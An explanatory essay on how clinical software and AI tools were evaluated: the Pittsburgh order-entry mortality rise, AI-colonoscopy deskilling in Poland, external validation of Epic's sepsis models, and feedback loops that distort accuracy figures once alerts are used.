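In October 2002, Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched the whole hospital to order-entry software in six days, expecting fewer medical errors and deaths. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) compared deaths before and after the switch among children transferred there from other hospitals for specialized care. In the 13 months before the switch, 39 of 1,394 such children died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%), compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate. After adjusting for other factors that affect mortality, Han and colleagues estimated that the odds of death were 3.28 times their earlier level (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

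The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) mentions an earlier study at the same hospital, which found significantly less harm from medication after the software arrived. Both findings can be true, because software can prevent a wrong dose for one child and delay an urgent dose for another. A hospital that tracked only medication harm would have called the rollout a success.

### How the work changed

Before the switch to order-entry software, staff could write orders while a sick child was still on the way. The first change listed in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes Implemented With Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006) is a rule that staff could not send orders until the child was present and registered. Important drugs were therefore less likely to be ready when the child arrived.

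The hospital also moved drug dispensing to a central pharmacy. Joseph Carcillo, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, explained the effect in an interview, *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). Before the move, a nurse at the bedside could take drugs from an automated cabinet and prepare them at once. Afterward, the doctor had to enter an order, then a nurse had to activate it and a pharmacist had to process it. While the pharmacist had the record open, the doctor could not add to it, even if the child was getting worse.

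Entering orders was slow too. Carcillo had expected to type an order on a screen, but a child coming into intensive care might require 10 to 20 clicks. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome of critically ill adult patients*, a study from a Saudi hospital, summarizes an analysis of the Pittsburgh case by the informatics researcher Dean Sittig and colleagues. They reported that a single order took one to two minutes, that the wireless network slowed at busy times, and that doctors had no order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for common situations). At that speed, entering ten orders for one child would have taken a doctor 10 to 20 minutes. Nurses also spent much of their time at terminals away from the bedside, and doctors and nurses talked less face to face.

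Most of these delays occurred while the software was working as intended, though computers sometimes froze. Carcillo thought the software's makers had designed it for general wards, where few patients need many drugs within minutes. Rehearsing one transfer, from the first telephone call to the first dose, would probably have exposed the registration rule and the trip to the central pharmacy. It would not have shown how many children might die as a result. Schneider and colleagues note that researchers had known for decades that hospital software changes workflows and communication. That warning was sound, but too general for the Pittsburgh hospital to predict from it that children in transit would be the patients most at risk.

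### How much the Pittsburgh figures can prove

Han and colleagues acknowledged that their before-and-after design could not establish cause and effect. Anything else that changed at the same time could be mistaken for an effect of the software, including differences in how sick the children were that the adjustment missed. Season was an obvious alternative explanation, because the five months after the switch ran from October to March. They therefore compared those months with the matching five months before the switch, and mortality was still higher after the switch.

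Schneider and colleagues objected that the hospital had changed several processes at once, so the software might not have been the cause. They are right that the figures cannot separate the effects of slow order entry from those of the central pharmacy or the registration rule. But for a manager deciding whether to adopt such a system, the effect of the whole package matters most. Separating the effects matters more afterwards, when the hospital has to decide what to fix.

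The five-month follow-up was too short to show that the tripled odds were permanent. Christopher Longhurst, who ran medical information systems at Stanford's children's hospital, says in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that the whole rise came from the first three months. Pittsburgh's staff later found causes and reversed it. A longer follow-up would have given a better estimate of the lasting effect, but averaging over two or three years might have hidden a few very dangerous months.

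The findings appeared in December 2005, 38 months after the switch. In *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality..."*, Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006) congratulated the researchers on having the courage to publish them.

### Similar software in Seattle and Stanford

Seattle's children's hospital adopted order entry about a year after Pittsburgh. In *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) compared deaths in the hospital's intensive care unit in the 13 months before and the 13 months after, and found a small decrease that could easily be chance. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford adopted order entry in November 2007. A study led by Longhurst found a 20% fall in mortality across the hospital over 18 months, according to the hospital's announcement, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010).

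| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients** | Children transferred from other hospitals | All admissions to children's intensive care | Nearly all inpatients |
| **Follow-up after the switch** | 5 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| **Mortality before** | 2.80% | 4.22% | 1.01 per 100 discharges |
| **Mortality after** | 6.57% | 3.46% | 0.72 per 100 discharges |
| **Estimated effect (95% interval)** | Odds 3.28 times as high (1.94 to 5.55) | Odds about 0.8 times as high (roughly 0.5 to 1.2) | 20% lower (0.8% to 40%) |

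The Seattle estimate in the last row is a rough calculation from the published death rates, not adjusted for how sick the patients were. All the intervals come from before-and-after comparisons, so none accounts for other changes at the hospital. Stanford's interval almost reaches zero, and the hospital said other improvements in care might have contributed.

The 284 children who came to Seattle's unit from elsewhere provide the most useful comparison with Pittsburgh. Their mortality fell from 9.6% (12 deaths) before the switch to 6.29% (10 deaths) after it. There were too few deaths to rule out a small or brief rise, but if the odds of death had tripled and stayed there, the unit would have recorded about 40 deaths after the switch.

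All three hospitals were Cerner customers. AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (2011), a summary from the US government's patient-safety agency, describes Seattle's software as the same system Pittsburgh used. The Saudi study describes it as a different one, perhaps because hospitals adapt the product so heavily. Longhurst said Stanford had made "a tremendous amount" of changes to its version. The three hospitals therefore shared a vendor, but their doctors did not see exactly the same screens.

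Seattle's preparation also differed. Before the switch, its leaders met with Pittsburgh's to find out what had gone wrong there. Seattle then prepared order sets, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the software, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Each measure addressed one of Pittsburgh's delays. Because the leaders spoke directly, Seattle learned about these delays two years before the journal article appeared.

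Stanford began its project a month after that article and included mortality among 32 indicators for its board. Stanford also switched everything on at once, according to Today's Hospitalist's *Finally some good news about CPOE*, so a slower rollout does not explain its better result. Training may have mattered more. *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007), a review of the Pittsburgh study, criticizes the Pittsburgh hospital for training its clinicians three months before they needed the skills.

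Longhurst's team found that urgent drugs, scans and laboratory results all came faster after the switch. Medication harm, which hospitals usually buy such software to reduce, did not change significantly. Longhurst suspects that the time saved helped reduce deaths. If so, changes in waiting time could explain the results at both hospitals, since Pittsburgh's version of the system lengthened the wait for treatment and Stanford's shortened it. This explanation is plausible but unproven, though a hospital can measure these waiting times in the first week.

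*Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) reports a comparison of Pittsburgh and Seattle by seven experts. It calls the two studies "almost non-comparable" and concludes that results often depend more on the organization than on the technology. Later evidence makes Pittsburgh look unusual. *Mortality before and after initiation of a computerized physician order entry system* (Keene, Ashton and colleagues, 2007) found no similar rise in mortality among children admitted directly to intensive care in New York. The Saudi study found almost no change among its adult patients. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients in hospital and primary healthcare settings*, a review of electronic records more generally, counts 23 results with a significant fall in mortality, 29 with no significant change and two with a rise. Hospitals that manage a rollout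 badly may be less likely to publish, so the true share of bad outcomes could be higher. Even so, a manager who predicted that a typical hospital would avoid a rise like Pittsburgh's would probably have been right. The average was a poor guide for Pittsburgh itself because the hospital had removed its fastest ways of getting emergency drugs.

### What trials predicted for AI-assisted colonoscopy

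In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Newer equipment includes AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the procedure. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

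The evidence for AI-assisted colonoscopy was much stronger than the evidence hospitals had for order entry in 2002. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. From those trials, a clinic could reasonably expect to find more adenomas when it used AI and the usual number when it did not.

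Budzyń and colleagues checked the second half of that expectation at four Polish centres, which had installed the AI in late 2021 for a randomized trial. The trial assigned each day to AI or no AI, and the equipment switched the AI on or off automatically, so doctors who had begun working with AI still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared those unassisted procedures with those the same 19 doctors had done in the three months before the AI arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation to allow for doctors getting used to the tool.

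| | Procedures | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

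### Other explanations for the fall

The greatest difficulty is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, midway through the study. The centres used the freed capacity to treat people on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. People who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas than those the centres had seen promptly. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall in adenoma detection, but did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

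With AI on, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. This pattern could arise because the patients had fewer adenomas or because doctors had become less watchful, so these results do not settle which explanation is right.

The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, though the drop among the men could be due to chance. Detection fell most at the centres that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were looking less carefully.

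It is also not clear that patients were worse off. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063 compared with 0.062) and slightly more cancers (eight compared with six). These numbers are too small to be reassuring, but the missed growths could have been mostly minor.

Specialists disagree about whether the effect is real. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that there were several reasons not to conclude that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, calls its findings "a reassuring signal" for AI-assisted colonoscopy. The Polish study is best read as a serious warning based on one difficult winter. It gives good reason to measure unassisted detection elsewhere,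 but not to assume that detection will fall by six points at every clinic.

### Why the trials could not reveal a loss of skill

Most trials of this kind compare colonoscopies with AI to colonoscopies without it. Random assignment makes the two groups of patients similar, but if the same doctors treat both groups, any change in the doctors affects both. Let *U₀* be a clinic's unassisted detection rate before AI arrives, *U₁* its unassisted rate once doctors have worked with AI, and *A* its rate with AI on. Then:

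benefit measured by the trial = *A* − *U₁*

change since before adoption = *A* − *U₀* = (*A* − *U₁*) − (*U₀* − *U₁*)

The trial's result does not include the last term, *U₀* − *U₁*, which is the loss of unassisted skill. In the Polish figures, AI seems to help by 2.9 points when days with it are compared with days without it, but detection with AI is 3.1 points lower than it was before adoption. If the whole six-point fall in unassisted detection was a loss of skill, adopting AI left the clinics finding fewer adenomas than before, even though it helped on the days they used it.

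Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group had often been using AI on other patients and may have lost skill as a result. This is reasonable, but the Polish data cannot show how large any overstatement was. A short trial might finish before doctors lost any skill, in which case its estimate would be accurate at the time but too optimistic a year later.

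To measure the loss, researchers need to compare unassisted procedures from before and after AI is introduced, both in clinics that adopt it and in similar clinics that do not. If the unassisted detection rate falls by six points where doctors use AI and by four where they do not, four of the six points probably come from something both groups experienced, such as the suspension of screening, and at most about two come from AI. Randomly choosing which clinics adopt AI would strengthen the comparison. Researchers could also show doctors the same recorded colonoscopies every few months, which would remove differences between patients, though doctors may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

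Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a time with AI and for a time without. If skills lost while using AI recover slowly, a doctor who starts with AI will carry the loss into the period without it, so researchers have to analyse the effect of the order. This carry-over would be a nuisance in an ordinary drug trial, but it is the effect researchers want to measure here.

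Any of these designs needs many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, researchers need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies in each period. For a fall half as large, they need about 3,400. The 19 Polish doctors averaged 76 such procedures each over both periods combined. A clinic tracking one doctor's figures would have almost no chance of noticing a loss of this size, and the doctor would have little chance either.

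### What Bainbridge had predicted

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), described the general problem in automated factories and aircraft almost 40 years before the Polish clinics installed their AI. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but still expect a person to take over when the automation fails. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may therefore have lost some of the skill needed to run it. People also tend to take over when something unusual is wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which people rarely have to correct, may need the most investment in operator training.

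The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy cautioned in 2019, two years before the Polish rollout, that AI might erode doctors' skills. In a later experiment, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. Budzyń and colleagues searched the medical literature up to November 2024 and found guidelines and reviews that mentioned the danger, but no original study that had measured it in colonoscopy. No one published a measurement until August 2025, more than three and a half years after the first centre switched on its AI, although the data collection had ended in 2022.

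Bainbridge's explanation fits the Polish case only partly. One of her remedies was to have operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift. The Polish doctors had far more practice than that, because they did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. Skills built over decades seem unlikely to fade from disuse in three months with that much practice. A change in attention is more plausible, if AI was responsible at all. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to support may become less motivated and less focused without it. This matters because extra practice can restore a fading skill but may do little for a doctor who has stopped searching the edges of the screen.

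Bainbridge raised another problem that may take longer to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, but she warned that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. All 19 Polish doctors had learned colonoscopy without AI, so the researchers had an earlier unassisted rate for comparison. A doctor who trains with AI from the first day has no such rate, and a clinic can find out what that doctor can do alone only by switching the AI off.

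## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors often cannot recognize sepsis while it is developing. Hundreds of hospitals therefore use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which supplies their electronic records. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic reported an AUROC range for each of the model's two versions, and outside researchers have since checked both.

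### Epic's figure for version 1 and Michigan's

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

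An alert is most useful when doctors have overlooked the illness. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Michigan's result was not unusual. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of version 1 at 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely better than random guessing, to 0.72, so even the best was below Epic's range. Almost none of this variation was due to chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital.

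The same review checked other Epic tools, and the company's figures were not always too high. For a score that warns of general deterioration, Epic's own sites averaged 0.80 and independent studies averaged 0.79. For a score of a patient's risk of dying, meant to guide end-of-life care, the figures were 0.89 and 0.76. A hospital could not have known from Epic's documentation which figures independent studies would confirm. Patel and colleagues add that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, in which case the true averages are lower.

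### Why the two figures differed

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains that his team and Epic defined sepsis differently. He does not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. But hospitals bill differently, and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

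Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the patient's score jumps at 12:15. An evaluation that includes the later score will count it in the model's favour, although the doctor suspected sepsis first. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when researchers restricted it to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

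The model's performance also varied with the patients a hospital treated. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters in total. Version 1 did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. But patient mix cannot explain the whole gap, because version 1 fell short of Epic's range at all nine hospitals.

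A hospital could have discovered some of this before switching the alert on. Specialists already knew that billing codes are an unreliable record of who had sepsis, so anyone who asked how Epic had defined its outcome had reason to doubt the figure. The effect of local patients is much harder to determine from documents, but a silent trial, which Patel and colleagues recommend as the minimum, would have measured it. Instead, hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and the Michigan results appeared three years after its release.

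### Version 2 and its workload

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It replaced the billing-based outcome with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ dysfunction. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records, and Epic recommends at least 35,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

This forecast was much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, just after each switched to a locally trained version 2. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but the work needed to catch the same share of cases varied far more. For each system, the table uses the score threshold at which the model catches 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

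| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| **Score needed for 60% sensitivity** | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| **Positive predictive value** | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| **Sepsis cases per 1,000 visits** | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
| **Visits flagged per 1,000** | About 190 | About 150 | About 85 | About 55 |

The last row is calculated from the others. To catch the same share of cases, Michigan's staff would have to evaluate more than three times as many patients per 1,000 as MetroHealth's. A manager could not have predicted this from the AUROC alone. Copying another hospital's threshold would not have worked either, because the same sensitivity corresponded to a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but Oregon had the highest positive predictive value because sepsis was more than three times as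 common there.

Sixty percent is also a generous estimate of the share of sepsis cases the model caught. Version 2 cannot score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that hour and had no count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the alert could not have helped any of them, it caught about 42% of all cases.

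Version 2's AUROC of 0.92 at MetroHealth also can't be compared directly with version 1's 0.63 at Michigan. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran version 1 silently on the same visits, and it scored between 0.65 and 0.84, better than in most earlier studies. Version 1 had not improved, so the test must have been easier. One likely reason is that the new study included emergency patients who soon went home, while the studies in the meta-analysis covered admitted patients. Version 2 still did better than version 1 at all four health systems, so the improvement is real, but it is smaller than the difference between 0.63 and 0.92.

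A silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, shows how strongly the choice of patients can affect an AUROC. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 on 198,494 visits and found an AUROC of 0.89. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, it was 0.75. More than two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home. Few of these patients had sepsis, and the model could easily rank most of them low. The AUROC also depended on how sepsis was defined. For the same patients and scores, it was 0.85 under a CDC definition and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality rules.

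Researchers also disagree about whether to judge the model once per patient or every time it produces a score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods in a silent trial at three Boston-area hospitals. Taking the highest relevant score from each stay gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Checking every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, lowered the AUROC to 0.53, because an early false alert could silence a later, correct one.

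The hourly result is probably too pessimistic for most users of version 2, because the Boston hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 over the same eight hours with a locally trained version. But the comparison does show a weakness of the usual method, since nurses respond to each alert as it arrives, when nobody knows which score will be the highest of the stay.

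### What hospitals did with the findings

In May 2025, Epic reported that 125 healthcare organizations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. By August, 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals in total, had version 2, but more than 100 still had version 1. This was four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after Epic released a replacement that addressed the study's main criticisms.

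Some of these organizations may have had good reasons to wait. Retraining version 2 takes data and skilled staff, and version 1 works better in some hospitals than in others. The count also leaves out what threshold each organization used and what staff did with the alerts. But version 1 fell short of Epic's range at all 11 sites in the meta-analysis, so it is unlikely that most remaining users had tested it and found it performed as promised. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without checking them locally. Health systems also do not have to act on a journal article, as they would on the recall of a faulty device.

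Nurses and doctors can respond sooner than their employers. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts in 2023. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes this low rate to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model. An organization in this position still officially has a sepsis alert, and its managers may believe that the alert protects patients.

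Established alerts are also hard to test. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but the four health systems relied on the alerts for patient care and could not switch them off. Mass General Brigham could do a silent trial because it had not yet decided whether to use the model. A clean measurement is therefore easiest to get before staff start receiving alerts.

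### How a working alert spoils the data used to check it

Once staff act on a good alert, successful treatment makes the model look worse, as it did in the hypothetical hospital. To extend that example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra help. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and treatment prevents half of the 80 from deteriorating. The table compares the model's records from a silent trial with its records after the hospital switches on the alert, and shows which measure stays reliable.

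| | Silent trial | Alert in use |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, stayed well | 120 | 160 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, stayed well | 780 | 780 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80% | 67% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 40% | 20% |
| **Negative predictive value** | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The alert has saved 40 patients, but their alerts appear in the records as false alarms. Only the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, is unaffected, because the alert did not change those patients' treatment.

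In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) used a published hospital model to simulate how treating flagged patients affects the model's measured performance. They took flagged patients who had gone untreated, simulated treating some of them, and changed some of the bad outcomes to good ones. The measured AUROC fell as clinicians intervened more often and as the treatment worked better. In a second simulation, the alert raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points. Measured sensitivity was then off by about 40% and positive predictive value by about 65%.

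Retraining the model on these records could make matters worse. The 40 patients whom the alert saved would appear in the new training data as people who were never in danger. The retrained model would give lower scores to similar patients, who might then get no alert and no early treatment. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give this kind of feedback as one reason a model's predictions may become inaccurate once a hospital uses it.

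Version 1's alerts may have prevented some sepsis at Michigan, making the model look worse than it was, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) raise the possibility in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Alerts cannot have changed the 1,709 cases that the model did not flag. For its true sensitivity to have been even 50%, there must have been another 1,709 cases among the patients it did flag. The researchers found 843, so the alerts would have had to prevent the other 866, about half. Even for more successful sepsis tools, researchers report reductions in deaths of less than a fifth.

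Sepsis alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if clinicians order both a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who would have recovered without them. If that patient also meets the organ-dysfunction criterion, the alert counts as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results for version 2. But the effect was probably small, because the rate of recorded sepsis did not change when the four systems switched to version 2, and the silent trials in Massachusetts found AUROCs in the same range (0.89 and 0.86).

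None of these studies can count patients who had sepsis but never received a culture and antibiotics. An alert might help these patients most, but a model trained on Sepsis-3 labels learns to classify them as not having sepsis.

### Predictions that make themselves true

An alert for a treatable illness usually makes its own predictions less accurate, but predictions can become more accurate when clinicians withhold treatment from patients predicted to do badly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients unnecessary radiotherapy. It trains a model on past records, in which patients with fast-growing tumours died sooner, and decides to treat only patients with slow-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

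To illustrate what the centre would see afterwards, suppose it has 100 patients of each kind and has treated all of them until now.

| Alive after six months | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| **AUROC of the model** | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients have died, but the model's AUROC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71, so a monitoring team that looked only at accuracy would report an improvement. Nothing in the records looks wrong, because the patients who died were the ones the model had predicted would die.

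A change in AUROC can therefore be a good or a bad sign, depending on how clinicians use the model and whom they treated before. If nobody received a treatment before and clinicians now give it to high-risk patients, a falling AUROC suggests that the treatment is helping. But if clinicians used to treat everyone and now treat only those at high risk, it suggests that the other patients are doing worse without the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results for a simple case in which the model divides patients into two groups and clinicians previously treated everyone alike. They leave more complicated models and treatment rules to later work.

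They also prove a result about calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. In a well-calibrated model, for example, 30% of the patients given a risk of 30% go on to have the event. If a model is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it to choose treatments, then it has been useless for that purpose, because either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the outcome.

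### Performative prediction

Computer scientists have a more general theory of such feedback. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their example is a bank that charges high interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default.

In ordinary machine learning, developers look for the model *θ* with the smallest average error on a fixed set of cases. In performative prediction, each model produces its own distribution of cases, *D*(*θ*), once people act on its predictions. Retraining finds the model that works best on the data the previous model produced. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on its own data returns the same model.

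Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same formula works for the bank. Suppose some borrowers have a 70% risk of default and others have a 30% risk. The bank sets interest rates according to predicted risk, which moves the actual risk further from 50%, by a fifth of the distance between the prediction and 50%. For the riskier borrowers, the first model predicts 70%, and the high interest rate raises the actual risk to 74%. After retraining, the model predicts 74% and the actual risk becomes 74.8%. Further rounds bring both to 75%, where they stay.

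The bank now has a stable and perfectly calibrated model, but its riskier customers default more often than they did before it existed. The most accurate model in this example would be worse for them. It would predict a risk of 83%, and about 77% of them would default. That prediction is too high, but its average squared error is smaller than the stable model's, because outcomes are easier to predict when the default rate is closer to 100%. A developer rewarded only for accuracy would therefore have a reason to push people towards the outcomes the model predicts.

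If a high score leads to effective help, as with a good sepsis alert, the feedback has the opposite sign. In the same formula, the actual risk falls from 70% to 66% after the first model, and repeated retraining settles at about 67%. The prediction is then accurate for patients who receive the current care but understates their risk without it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if small changes in the model have only small effects on the data and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, it may never settle. The proof concerns accuracy and does not show whether anyone is better off.

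### Designs that avoid the problem

A silent trial avoids the feedback, but it has to end when the hospital starts using the model. After that, the hospital can hide the output for a small, randomly chosen comparison group of patients, so that the model's alerts don't affect its accuracy in that group. Ansari and colleagues point out that this is ethically difficult, because once staff depend on an alert, patients without it may be at greater risk.

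van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomized trial, in which chance determines which caregivers have access to the model. Researchers then compare what happens to the two groups of patients. Such a trial measures directly whether using the model helps, so it does not matter that treatment has spoiled the accuracy figures. But a disappointing result can be hard to interpret. The model may be inaccurate, staff may not trust it, or there may be no effective treatment for the condition it predicts.

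Another option is to correct the figures. In the worked example, the hospital can recover the true positive predictive value by adding the 40 prevented cases to the 40 that occurred, which gives 80 of 200, or 40%. Ansari and colleagues derived general formulas for this, and in their simulations the corrected figures closely matched the true ones. In a real hospital, nobody observes prevented cases, so analysts must estimate them from the effect of the treatment. If doctors tend to treat sicker patients and the records do not fully capture how sick they were, the estimate will be wrong. The method also assumes a single prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

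Hospitals can track negative predictive value without correction, provided that staff respond only to alerts and do not look at the scores of unflagged patients. In the worked example, if missed cases doubled from 20 to 40 and the model still flagged 200 patients, negative predictive value would fall from 97.5% to 95%. Hospitals could tell from this drop that the model was missing more patients, but not whether it was producing more false alarms.

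Developers can also change what the model predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) recommends "prediction under intervention", in which a model estimates a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. A prediction of what would happen without antibiotics can still be correct if a doctor then gives them. Such models work best with data from randomized trials, since using ordinary records requires the same difficult adjustments for who received treatment and why.

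### Evidence that sepsis alerts help patients

Few studies of sepsis alerts measure what happens to patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies and found that only three had measured the effects of using the alert. One was a cluster-randomized trial in Thailand. In that trial, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the other group. The other two studies examined the American tools COMPOSER and TREWS and found fewer deaths, though neither assigned patients at random.

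The University of California San Diego introduced the sepsis prediction model COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. Its designers tried to reduce false alarms by having it label unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that the alerts went to nurses, who received an average of 1.65 each per month. For more than half of the alerts, the nurse answered that they would notify a doctor immediately.

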